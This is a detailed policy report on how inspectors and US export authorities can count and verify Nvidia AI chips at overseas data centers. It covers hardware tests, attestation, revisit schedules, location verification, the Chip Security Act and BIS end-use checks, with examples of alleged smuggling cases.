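Weighing is a quick way to screen many boxes because the inspector does not have to open them. At one box a minute, weighing 2,107 boxes would take about 35 hours. The inspector can compare the results with the maker's specification and the weight on the original shipping papers. A box that is 60 kilograms too light needs opening. Weighing cannot replace a test of the hardware, though, because a box of the right weight could still contain something other than the labelled server.

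Switching the server on is a much bigger improvement, because a non-working replica fails immediately. A dishonest operator could still install software that displays false serial numbers. The inspector can reduce this risk by starting the server from their own drive, after the operator removes any drives with customers' data. The server's built-in firmware would remain, so this check is still weaker than attestation.

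### A computing task as a test

A computing task tests whether the hardware can do what the claimed model can do. The inspector's program can fill two large matrices, or tables of numbers, with random values and have the chip multiply them. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, or about 8.8 trillion when n = 16,384.

An H100's total processing performance of 15,824 corresponds to 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers (989 × 16 = 15,824). At that speed, 1,000 such multiplications would take about 9 seconds. An older A100, with a peak of 312 trillion operations a second, would need about 28 seconds. Real chips run slower than their peak speeds, so the inspector should compare the measured time with that of a server known to be genuine.

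The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so an inspector needs a task that fills the memory, as well as a speed test, to tell them apart.

The inspector can check the results on an ordinary laptop without repeating the work. Suppose the server reports that A times B is C. The inspector picks a random list of zeros and ones, x, and calculates A(Bx) and Cx, which will match if C is correct, apart from small rounding differences. If C is wrong, each random x has at least an even chance of producing a mismatch, so the chance that ten of them all miss the error is less than 1 in 1,000. Checking each x takes about 6n² operations, which for matrices of this size is about 1/5,500 of the work of the original multiplication.

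The inspector should disconnect the server from all networks before the test, because a networked server could get the correct answer from another machine. A meter on the server's power cables provides a second check. Eight H100 modules rated at 700 watts each can draw 5.6 kilowatts, so the server's power use should rise sharply when the task starts and fall when it ends.

A server that passes could still contain the wrong chips, since an operator could have sold the listed H100s and replaced them with 8 others that multiply matrices just as fast. To tell one H100 from another, the inspector needs an identifier that nobody can transfer by moving a sticker or alter through software.

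### How an Nvidia chip proves its identity

Attestation provides such an identifier by using a secret key built into the chip. The key belongs to a pair. The chip uses the private key to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without learning the private one. Nvidia's attestation tools support the H100 and later data-center GPUs, but not the older A100. The process has six main steps:

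1. During manufacturing, Nvidia gives the chip a unique private key and signs a certificate for the matching public key. The private key is meant never to leave the chip.
2. Years later, the inspector's computer generates a new random number and sends it to the chip as a challenge.
3. The chip prepares a report that includes the random number and measurements of its firmware and settings. The measurements are digital fingerprints, which change if someone alters what they describe.
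4. The chip signs the report and returns it with a chain of certificates. The chain connects the signing key to the chip's built-in identity, and that identity to Nvidia.
5. The inspector's computer follows the chain to a root certificate that the inspector got from Nvidia, and checks that Nvidia has not revoked any certificate along the way.
6. The computer checks the signature, confirms that the report contains the right random number, and compares the measurements with the reference values that Nvidia publishes.

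The random number prevents an operator from replaying a report that the chip signed before leaving the building. A non-working replica cannot answer the challenge. A working imitation could answer but would have no valid certificate, and a genuine chip with altered firmware should fail when the computer compares the measurements.

A valid report proves that Nvidia made the chip but doesn't show which board on the inspector's list it belongs to. The certificate identifies a key, while the list from the earlier sections identifies boards by serial number, so Nvidia or the server builder would have to supply a record linking the two. Without that record, an operator could pass inspection by presenting a genuine chip under another chip's serial number. For future deliveries, the seller could run attestation before shipping each server and keep the results with the shipment record. For chips already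 in use, an inspector could record their identities at the first visit, but this would show only that later inspectors were seeing the same chips.

Attestation needs the same precaution as a computing task, because the signature proves that a particular chip produced it but not that the chip is inside the server being inspected. The inspector should disconnect the server from all networks, run the challenge from a computer connected directly to it, and save the signed report. If checking for revoked certificates requires the internet, the computer can do the check afterward.

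Setting up the test may take longer than running it. Nvidia developed its attestation tools for confidential computing, a mode that protects customers' data from the machine's operator. An operator that does not use this mode may have to change settings and restart its servers, and some servers may lack the necessary processors or software. Once the servers are ready, software can challenge all eight chips in a server within minutes, and technicians can work on many servers at once.

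Inspectors also have to trust Nvidia to protect its signing keys and keep accurate records. An exporter or a BIS officer would probably accept that, but a foreign government might not accept an American company's certificates as evidence under a treaty. Someone who extracted a chip's private key could also make another device answer in its place. Extracting keys from thousands of chips should be difficult and expensive, since each chip has its own, but the risk is a reason to combine attestation with physical checks.

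At the example site, inspectors could follow Avellar and Grunewald by first looking for the 294 sampled serial numbers and then requesting attestation from those chips. If they feared that 13 of the 1,250 servers were replicas, they would need to test the 257 servers calculated earlier. At 20 minutes per server, that would take one team about 86 hours, or five teams working eight-hour shifts a little over two days.

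### Testing servers that are still in boxes

The alleged staging in the Super Micro case took place in warehouses, where inspectors can't use their best tests (computing tasks and attestation) without extra equipment. Neither test needs an internet connection, but both need electricity, and an ordinary warehouse may not have the right outlets. A liquid-cooled server also needs a supply of coolant.

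An inspector who plans to open a random sample of boxes can first weigh every box to help find suspicious ones. The inspector can then run an attestation challenge on the chips in the opened servers, either at the warehouse or at a nearby data center.

If the inspector moves servers to a data center, someone from the inspection team should travel with them or seal them first, so that nobody can swap them on the way. Unpacking, connecting and testing a server might take two hours. Testing five would take ten hours and give a 97 percent chance of finding a replica if half the servers in the warehouse are fake.

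Finding a small number of replicas is much harder. If 1,250 servers were in boxes and 13 were replicas, the inspector would need to test 257, which would take more than 500 hours. The inspector could instead report the boxes as counted but untested and return when the servers are running. A seller can also refuse to ship more servers until the customer has installed the earlier ones and their chips have passed attestation. Prosecutors allege that the buyer in this case had already sent its servers to China, which would have made that condition hard to meet.

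## Checking again after the inspectors leave

A count of the example site shows only how many of its 10,000 chips were there on the day of the visit. Some could be moved within a month, since thirteen servers fit on one truck and the operator may know that nobody is likely to return soon. A seller, lender or export-control official who relies on the count therefore has to decide when and how to check again.

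### The data centers that were allegedly emptied

In December 2025, the technology news outlet The Information reported that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. Six unnamed people told the outlet that the chips first went to data centers in countries that could lawfully buy them, and that smugglers then took the servers apart and brought them into China in pieces. According to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, those data centers were in Southeast Asia, and Nvidia or its partners had installed and tested the hardware there. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* adds that shell companies allegedly bought the servers and set up the data centers as fronts.

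The chips were removed from the data center after passing an inspection by companies that develop server equipment, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). If so, the inspectors may have done nothing wrong. They would have found genuine, working chips at the right address, whereas the auditors in the Super Micro case allegedly saw replicas. A second visit would have easily exposed the scheme, even without a serial-number check, because the data center would have been empty.

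The story still rests on The Information's six sources, because the other articles draw on its reporting. Nvidia said it had not "seen any substantiation or received tips" and called the scheme "farfetched", according to *DeepSeek Accused of Using Smuggled NVIDIA Chips*. A year later, on December 3, 2026, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang was speaking about smuggling in general, so his statement does not confirm the account about DeepSeek.

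### How long missing chips can go unnoticed

Suppose inspectors return to a site at random times, on average once every T years, and always notice when chips are missing. Chips that leave for good will then go unnoticed for T years on average, because the average wait for the next random visit is T years from any date, however long ago the last visit was. The chance that nobody has noticed after t years is e^(−t/T). If visits instead came at fixed intervals of T years and the chips left on a random date, the average time before anyone noticed would be half of T.

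| Average time between visits | Chance nobody has noticed after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 14% | 2% | Under 0.1% |
| 6 months | 37% | 14% | 2% |
| 1 year | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 3 years | 85% | 72% | 51% |
| 10 years | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Even yearly visits leave enough time for a large training run on the missing chips. By the estimate given earlier, a run of 10^25 operations would take 314 H100s a year, so 760 H100s could finish it in about five months. If visits are random and happen once a year on average, there is about a 66 percent chance that nobody would notice the missing chips before the run finished.

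How often inspectors can return depends on how many sites there are. Grunewald proposes about 70 inspections a month for every million chips, or about 840 a year. If inspectors spread those visits evenly and every site had 10,000 chips, each site would get a visit about every six weeks. With 1,000 chips per site, the wait would average about 14 months, and with 100 chips, almost 12 years. Under the proposal, inspectors would visit larger sites more often, so small ones would wait even longer. BIS has to divide its visits among many kinds of exports, so it would probably take longer than this to return.

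If each visit has only a probability q of revealing the loss, the average delay rises to T/q. Suppose dummies have replaced 13 of the 1,250 servers at the example site. Testing 37 random servers has about a 32 percent chance of finding a dummy, so yearly visits would take about three years on average to reveal the loss.

The model also shows why a fixed schedule is risky. If inspectors come every March, an operator can send chips away in April and have 11 months before anyone looks. Rehman objects to the word "periodic" in the Chip Security Act for a similar reason, arguing that inspections have to be random or at very short notice. Inspectors should draw each date at random, without regard to the last one. If they instead visit on one random day in each calendar year, an operator inspected in January knows that nobody will come back until the next January.

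### Video walkthroughs

Inspectors can check a site more often if they do it remotely. Avellar and Grunewald propose video walkthroughs, in which an employee of the site carries a camera through the building while the inspector gives directions over a live link. The employee shows the outside of the building, the server rooms and the rack labels. The inspector can also ask to see a random sample of serial numbers or have particular servers opened, then compare the results with export and inventory records.

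A remote walkthrough requires no flights and only a few hours of staff time. Checking 59 random servers is enough to detect a 5 percent shortfall with 95 percent confidence, and it takes about two hours if reading each server's label takes two minutes. The inspector could also call with an hour's notice, while BIS has to arrange a visit abroad through the US embassy.

The main weakness is that the operator controls the camera. Avellar and Grunewald warn that AI could generate a false video feed in real time, and they rate the method's effectiveness as medium. They suggest giving unpredictable instructions, such as to hold up a code the inspector has just supplied, and using a camera that adds signed time and location data to the video. The inspector should also ask for one continuous shot from the street to the racks, which makes it harder to show a different building.

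An authentic video can still show fake servers. In the Super Micro case, an auditor who was not on site allegedly received photos and videos of replicas. An inspector on a video call should therefore pick some servers and request attestation from their chips, using a random number chosen during the call.

### Fixed cameras

Cameras left at the site can record what happens between visits. For nuclear inspections, the IAEA places surveillance cameras in containers that reveal tampering. A United Nations commission in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at test stands for missile engines.

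For data centers, Avellar and Grunewald would have the inspector control an encrypted video stream, and each camera would carry a digital certificate to prove which device recorded the footage. Each camera would also be in view of another, which would record anyone tampering with it. Laser scanners could also detect movement around the equipment, so someone faking the video would have to deceive both systems.

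Cameras are intrusive mostly during installation, but maintaining them and reviewing the footage is a continuing cost. Suitable equipment may also be hard to find. Avellar and Grunewald write that cameras of the standard the IAEA uses are not commercially available. They found one commercial model with digital certificates but could not confirm that it records the time and place in its footage.

Cameras at the doors and loading docks would be cheaper than cameras in every aisle, and less likely to record customers' equipment. The example site returned 45 failed chips and moved 30 servers in a year, few enough that an inspector could ask for the paperwork for every departure on camera. However, a camera at the dock shows boxes rather than chips, and single modules are much easier to miss than whole servers, so the inspector still needs to check inside the remaining servers.

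### Requests to return a chip within 48 hours

BIS could also use the return requests described in the section on sampling, which require an owner to send a specified chip to a US embassy or similar office at short notice. If the chip does not arrive, arrives late or shows signs of tampering, BIS would investigate further or inspect the site.

A program of 500 checks a year would cost about $22,000 per check, and a program of 5,000 would cost about $2,400 per check, according to the CNAS estimates given earlier. Each office that receives chips needs secure storage and staff who can recognize replicas and swapped serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

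The burden on owners should be small if they can remove one chip at a time, since data centers already replace failed chips. BIS could lend them a spare while the requested chip is away. But with the A100 baseboards described earlier, an owner might have to ship all eight chips on a baseboard to prove that it has the requested one.

Unlike video, a return request lets an expert handle the chip in a place the owner does not control. However, it mainly shows that the chip was in the right country, not that it was at the right site. Each request tests only one chip. If BIS asked the example site for five random chips a month and 1,000 were missing, it would take about two months on average to request a missing one. If 100 were missing, it would take about 20 months.

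Researchers disagree about the method's value. Avellar and Grunewald rate its effectiveness as high, the same as on-site inspection. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes both mail-in and video inspections as less robust than timing a chip's responses over a network.

### Location verification

A chip that takes longer to answer a message may be farther away. Location verification uses this fact to limit where the chip can be. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random challenge and starts a timer. The chip signs the challenge with its secret key and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the time sets a maximum distance:

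d ≤ c × t / 2

Here d is the distance, t is the round-trip time, and c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If the answer reaches a server in Singapore after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometers away. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 13 milliseconds. In practice it would take longer, because signals in optical fiber travel at about two-thirds the speed of light.

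A slow answer shows much less. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip may be in Hainan, or in Singapore on a busy network. The server can repeat the challenge many times and use the fastest answer, since delays can only make the chip seem farther away. Measurements from several landmark servers can narrow the area.

The location estimate is still too rough to replace a visit. CSET puts its accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That may be enough to distinguish Singapore from China, but not one Singapore data center from another. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips* finds the method much less precise than GPS, but harder to falsify and precise enough to help enforce export controls.

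Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. Grunewald's physical audits would cost about $2.5 million a year for every million chips. Timing might not be cheaper for the first million chips, but its cost should grow more slowly with the number of chips. CSET also expects timing to scale better than physical inspections and calls its cost "feasible but non-trivial".

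The method has several known weaknesses. Operators can distort the timings by sending traffic over unusual routes, and someone who takes control of a landmark server can falsify the measurements. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmark servers near high-risk countries and a registry of where each chip should be. CSET proposes that a third party certified by BIS run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest, and that one organization be responsible for knowing each chip's intended location, even after resales.

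Location verification can't find a chip that is switched off, in a warehouse or on a truck, because the chip can't respond. In the alleged DeepSeek scheme, the useful warning would have been that the servers stopped responding in Southeast Asia when the smugglers took them apart, because the smugglers would have had little reason to reconnect them to the landmark servers once they were in China.

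US authorities have secretly placed tracking devices in selected chip shipments that they considered at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). The devices can help investigators follow a suspicious shipment, but they are not a routine check on every chip.

### Nvidia's fleet software

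Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence as an optional tool for customers in 2025. It uses server data and communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that the tool is free and monitors more than 100,000 data-center GPUs.

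A voluntary tool is unlikely to catch many smugglers, since they can decline to install it. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out GPUs) outside the United States. A reseller with customers in Malaysia told Martin that the new US rules were another hurdle for honest buyers, but that the company would gladly adopt the software if it helped customers get approval.

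According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia's announcement gives no start date, no list of chip models and no penalty for operators that refuse. The tool relies on attestation that works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, although Nvidia's separate attestation tools also support the H100. A site full of H100s might therefore get little benefit from the requirement.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of repeated checking. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026), and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a companion bill. The bill lists on-site audits, periodic declarations by license holders, and location checks based on response times. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion.

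The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a security mechanism for exported chips. Rehman considers this and other deadlines far too long and notes that the May 2025 version had shorter ones.

By July 2026, lawmakers were moving to add the bill and two other chip measures to the annual defense bill, a move that Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Tim Scott, the chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on December 3 (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). He was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of December 4, negotiators had not released the final text and the measures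 were not law. Faisal describes the Chip Security Act as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so it may not make timing checks compulsory.

Supporters argue that the government loses track of chips once they leave the country. In AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress writes that BIS has "no reliable way" to know where chips end up and argues that location checks would help it direct its limited resources. Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* cites the alleged $2.5 billion smuggling ring as evidence that current enforcement is not enough. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, also supports the bill and wants officials to know which country each exported chip goes to.

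The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment. Avellar and Grunewald report a successful basic prototype on H100s. That prototype and Nvidia's own software make it hard to argue that the technology can't work at all, but they don't show that it would work against a determined smuggler.

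Critics have a better argument, which is that a chip's location doesn't reveal who controls or uses it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* points out that a GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company or sitting in a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The timing measurement would be the same in both cases. CSET supports a more cautious version of the policy that would let companies choose their own method at first. BIS could then require the methods that worked best in testing, or keep the choice open.

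### Combining signals and visits

Avellar and Grunewald would use timing checks as a continuous first warning, with periodic video inspections and on-site visits for high-risk exports or unexplained results. CSET similarly proposes physical inspections to follow up leads from timing checks.

Inspectors need to be able to tell ordinary failures from suspicious ones. If the example site replaces 45 chips a year and each is silent for two weeks, fewer than two will be silent for this reason at any time, on average. Ten whole servers that go silent together and stay silent for a week would need an explanation. If the operator blames a power failure, the inspector can ask for a video walkthrough the same day. If the servers are missing or the operator refuses the walkthrough, someone should visit.

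Random visits should continue even when there are no alarms. Suppose the timing checks lead inspectors to discover 80 percent of departures within three weeks, and random visits, made once a year on average, catch the rest. The average delay before discovery falls from 52 weeks with random visits alone to about 13, but more than 10 of those 13 weeks come from departures the timing checks miss. Responding to alarms in one week instead of three would cut the average delay by less than two weeks, while doubling the frequency of random visits would cut it by about five.

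Visits can also make the signals more useful, because inspectors can record each chip's identity and how long it normally takes to respond to a landmark server. If a chip later responds much more slowly, they have a reason to inspect it again. If a count reveals a missing chip, they can check when it last responded, challenge the remaining chips more often and ask the owner to send some of them to an embassy.

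## Government end-use checks: powers, staff and results

When servers stop responding or an operator refuses a video walkthrough, someone with authority has to visit. For chips exported under US rules, BIS usually does this through its end-use checks. BIS can restrict future supplies to a company that refuses to cooperate, so its officers have more leverage than a private auditor. But BIS has only about a dozen people abroad to check every kind of controlled export, and it has often failed to act on what they found.

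### Checks before and after shipment

*Export Control Officer (ECO) Program*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes two kinds of check. In a pre-license check, an officer visits a prospective buyer before the Commerce Department decides on a license application, to find out whether the company is what it claims to be. In a post-shipment verification, the officer confirms that the buyer received the goods lawfully and is using them as the rules allow. BIS can also verify exports that needed no license, which matters for AI chips because buyers in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore generally did not need a license before the November 2026 rule.

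An officer making a pre-license check at the example site would have no chips to count, but could check whether the building had the space and power for 1,250 servers. Only a post-shipment verification could show whether the 10,000 chips are there.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) makes very few visits before it grants a license. It completed 1,840 checks in fiscal year 2025, which ended that September, but only 54 were pre-license checks, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. BIS processed about 30,500 license applications in calendar year 2025, so it visited the buyer first in roughly one case out of 565 and relied on documents for the rest. The regulations that CustomsMobile reproduces call for a purchase order with each application for AI chips, which at least gives officials a quantity to compare with later deliveries.

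### Who goes, and who picks the site

Export control officers made about 88 percent of the checks in fiscal 2025. They are BIS special agents who temporarily join the US Foreign Commercial Service and work from embassies and consulates. BIS lists eleven officer positions: two each in Beijing and Frankfurt, and one each in New Delhi, Helsinki, Singapore, Hong Kong, Dubai, Istanbul and Taipei. It also has an analyst in Ottawa. The officer in Singapore also handles Malaysia and Australia, so one person covers two of the three countries where Avellar and Grunewald see a high risk of chip diversion.

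Two agents based in the United States travel to countries outside the officers' regions. Other embassy staff also make checks for BIS, including employees of the International Trade Administration, whose main job is to help American companies sell abroad. In a study of firearms exports, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that neither BIS nor the International Trade Administration had guidance on keeping these conflicting duties apart, and that BIS could not be sure these employees were qualified and impartial. An embassy employee who mostly helps Nvidia's customers would face the same conflict when counting their chips.

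Specialists usually choose which sites the officers visit, using shipping records, license files and intelligence reports to pick exports that look risky. In its audit of checks related to Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General interviewed the eight specialists who made the selections and found that they searched millions of records largely by hand. One looked at exports from the past 12 months, while another went back five years. None carried out a formal risk assessment, and most did not know or use the main document that sets BIS's priorities.

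Because the specialists look for suspicious exports, their results are weak evidence about exports in general. Their checks are also a poor substitute for the random samples described earlier, since they may never check a smuggler whose paperwork looks ordinary.

### What an officer can ask for, and what happens after a refusal

An officer can ask to see the goods, the people in charge and the records of the sale, and can photograph what is there. But American agents have no police powers abroad, so they need the host government's consent to work there and the company's consent to enter. Avellar and Grunewald explain that, for the same reason, arresting anyone requires an indictment by the Department of Justice and usually extradition, although BIS can fine a foreign company on its own authority.

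BIS's main leverage is the buyer's need for more American goods. If officers cannot confirm that a company is legitimate, BIS can put it on the Unverified List without finding any wrongdoing. Sellers then can no longer use license exceptions for that customer and must get a signed statement from it before shipping, according to Diaz Trade Law's *U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)*. BIS can also refuse a pending license, and it screens later applications more closely.

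The Entity List is much harsher. Sellers need a license to supply the companies on it, and BIS says it granted only 16 new licenses in the last three quarters of 2025. Since October 2022, BIS has also used this list to pressure governments. If a host government blocks a check and the check is still incomplete 60 days after the company went on the Unverified List, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List. The company can lose its supplies because of its government's decision, which gives it a reason to lobby the government to allow the check.

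The policy may have worked in China. Post-shipment verifications approved for China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023, which began the same month as the policy. However, China also lifted its pandemic restrictions that winter, which may explain part of the increase.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment verifications | Exports per verification |
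|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | about 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | about 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | about 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | about 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | about 10,300 |

These figures come from the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. They make coverage look worse than it is, because the exports include goods that don't need inspection, such as farm products. BIS made this objection to a similar comparison in the Russia and Belarus audit. But it also rejected the inspector general's recommendation to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that an arbitrary target would push staff to rush. The sampling formulas given earlier would provide a non-arbitrary target.

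### How many checks fail

The inspector general's audit gives ratings for 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. BIS rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. Only the unfavorable checks, 5.6 percent of the total, showed signs of a violation. In the unverified 14 percent, the officer could not complete the check, which may mean that the company was hiding something or had moved. BIS nevertheless cites the combined share of unfavorable and unverified checks, almost 20 percent, as proof that its checks are effective.

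These rates are not a reliable guide to AI chips, because BIS chose exports that looked suspicious and the checks covered many kinds of goods. Neither BIS's annual summary nor the inspector general's audits list the number or results of AI chip checks separately. A newer law requires the Commerce Department to report to Congress each year on licenses and end-use checks, but according to Mondaq it covers companies in countries under US arms embargoes, such as China, that are on the Entity List or a similar military list. A front company in Malaysia that had never come under suspicion would not appear in those reports.

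A favorable rating is also reliable only if the officer's check of the items can distinguish real ones from replicas. In the alleged Super Micro scheme, the replicas shown to a BIS officer in December 2025 had the right labels.

### Checks left open

The inspector general found that 99 of the 642 verifications BIS approved for China and Hong Kong between fiscal 2020 and 2024 were still open. Nobody had carried out 23 of them. Most of the other 76 had taken place, but specialists had not finished rating them and sending them to a supervisor. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, because the agency's case system cannot send reminders.

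The 23 missed checks probably did not let a large AI cluster go undetected. The exports involved were worth $1.75 million, enough to buy about seven servers with eight H100s each at the price used earlier. The unfinished follow-up is more worrying. Specialists had failed to open preliminary investigations after five checks and had failed to put companies on the internal watch list after 13 checks.

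The Russia and Belarus audit found the same problem on a larger scale. Specialists had not opened investigations after 7 of the 38 unfavorable checks. After the 94 unverified checks, they left 15 companies off the watch list and took almost two years to add one other. Only eight of the 94 checks led to a place on the public Unverified List. In one case, a company supposedly based in Hong Kong had no premises there and did not answer BIS. The officer recommended listing it, but the specialist never put it forward, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

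BIS agreed with both recommendations in the China audit but objected to the conclusion that its enforcement was inadequate. It said end-use checks are only one part of enforcement and that the current administration was fixing weaknesses it had inherited. The objection is partly fair, since BIS also investigates smugglers and seizes goods. But companies have less reason to fear failing a check if they know BIS may take two years to act on the failure.

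### Checks compared with chips

The 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025 took place in 73 countries and covered everything BIS controls. If all of them had been for AI chips, BIS would have made one visit for every 543 of the million controlled chips that CNAS estimated were abroad in 2023. The stock has grown since then, but a single visit can cover thousands of chips, so visits per site is a better measure. At the rate Grunewald proposes, about 840 inspections a year per million chips, 1,840 visits would be enough for about 2.2 million chips, with no visits left for aircraft parts, machine tools or anything else.

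The visits are also short. If eleven officers made 88 percent of the checks, each made about 147 in the year, or one every 1.7 working days including travel and paperwork. Opening the roughly 267 servers in the example site's sample would take one team 134 hours, or about 17 working days. That would take the place of ten ordinary checks for an officer, so BIS officers probably cannot do such counts routinely.

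Funding for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) roughly doubled between fiscal 2013 and 2024, and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585, according to GAO. For fiscal 2026, the agency requested $239 million for defense-related work, which includes most of its enforcement, compared with about $117 million in 2024. In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), it promises a significant increase in enforcement at home and abroad. The $450 million request for fiscal 2027 would increase funding further. These are requests rather than appropriations, but Congress has given BIS extra money specifically to hire export control officers.

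### Records that approved data centers must keep

The Data Center Validated End User program was meant to provide the current inventories that ordinary export records lack. Under this program, BIS approves an operator in advance so that it can receive chips without a separate license for each shipment, and the operator accepts security and reporting duties in return. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* reproduces the conditions:

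| Duty | How it helps a count | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Report the chips at each facility every February 1 and August 1 | Gives an expected number for each site | Asks for quantities and types, not serial numbers |
| Include chips lost, damaged, broken, moved or resold | Explains changes such as the example site's 45 returns and 240 moved chips | The operator reports them itself |
| Take an inventory on arrival, and report theft, loss or tampering within 30 days | Connects the site's register to the shipment | Covers only what arrived |
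| Keep records for five years and show them to BIS on request | Lets an officer trace a chip's history | The operator writes the records |
| Cooperate with BIS audits of records and facilities | Gives BIS a right to inspect that ordinary buyers have not agreed to | Sets no schedule for visits |

An outside assessor must also certify the operator's security controls every year, but this does not involve counting chips. An operator that sent servers away on February 2 would not have to include the change in a regular report until August.

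It is doubtful whether operators can be held to these duties. The duties come from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which set worldwide limits on chip exports. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. BIS's regulatory plan scheduled the formal rescission before the end of fiscal 2026, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, but the duties were still in the published regulations in late August. Avellar and Grunewald still treated the inventory logs and reports as current requirements in September. BIS had created the program in 2024, before the AI Diffusion Rule expanded it, so rescission might restore an earlier version instead of ending it. Until BIS settles this, an inspector should get the same duties written into the license or the sales contract.

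### Licensed sales to China

In January 2026 BIS began reviewing applications to sell H200s and similar chips to China case by case. It had previously presumed that it would refuse them. Its conditions included testing by an independent laboratory in the United States, a limit on sales to China relative to sales to US customers, and screening of the Chinese buyers' own customers.

The laboratory test confirms the chips' performance before they leave. This prevents a seller from shipping a faster chip under an H200 license, but it does not show where the chips are a year later. To check their location, BIS would still need post-shipment verifications in China, where it has two officers in Beijing and one in Hong Kong and needs the Chinese government's cooperation. The laboratory could help by recording each chip's serial number and attestation identity for those later checks.

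### What partner governments can add

Host governments have powers that BIS lacks, such as searching a building under their own laws. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials jointly conducted an on-site check at Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under investigation for possible chip diversion, and interviewed its chief executive, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). A joint visit gives BIS access if the host country wants to enforce American rules or suspects a breach of its own.

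In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that companies need a permit to export, transship or move high-performance AI chips of American origin through the country. They must notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance. Permit records could help BIS reconcile a count, because chips that left the example site lawfully should appear in them. Smugglers will not apply for permits, but the requirement gives Malaysian customs officers their own grounds to stop a shipment without one.

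For operators approved in only one country and headquartered outside a group of close US allies, the approved-data-center conditions include an arrangement between their government and the United States. Such an arrangement could settle in advance how quickly inspectors may enter, as the Additional Protocol does for nuclear inspections. BIS says its 2025 technology agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates contain security commitments, but its annual report does not mention physical counts.

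### Reports that chip cases stalled

Finding missing chips achieves little if nobody investigates. In November 2026, *The New York Times* reported that Commerce Department investigators were months into an inquiry about a Singaporean company when their work suddenly halted. Slashdot's headline for the story, *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), links the halt to Nvidia. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) then reported that former officials described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and alleged that the department had failed to act on evidence of smuggling.

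The allegations broadened on December 3. Dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China had nearly stopped in 2025, according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026). Investigators grew so frustrated with interference from Lutnick and others that they began taking cases to the FBI. "Cases died inside Commerce," said one former official quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026).

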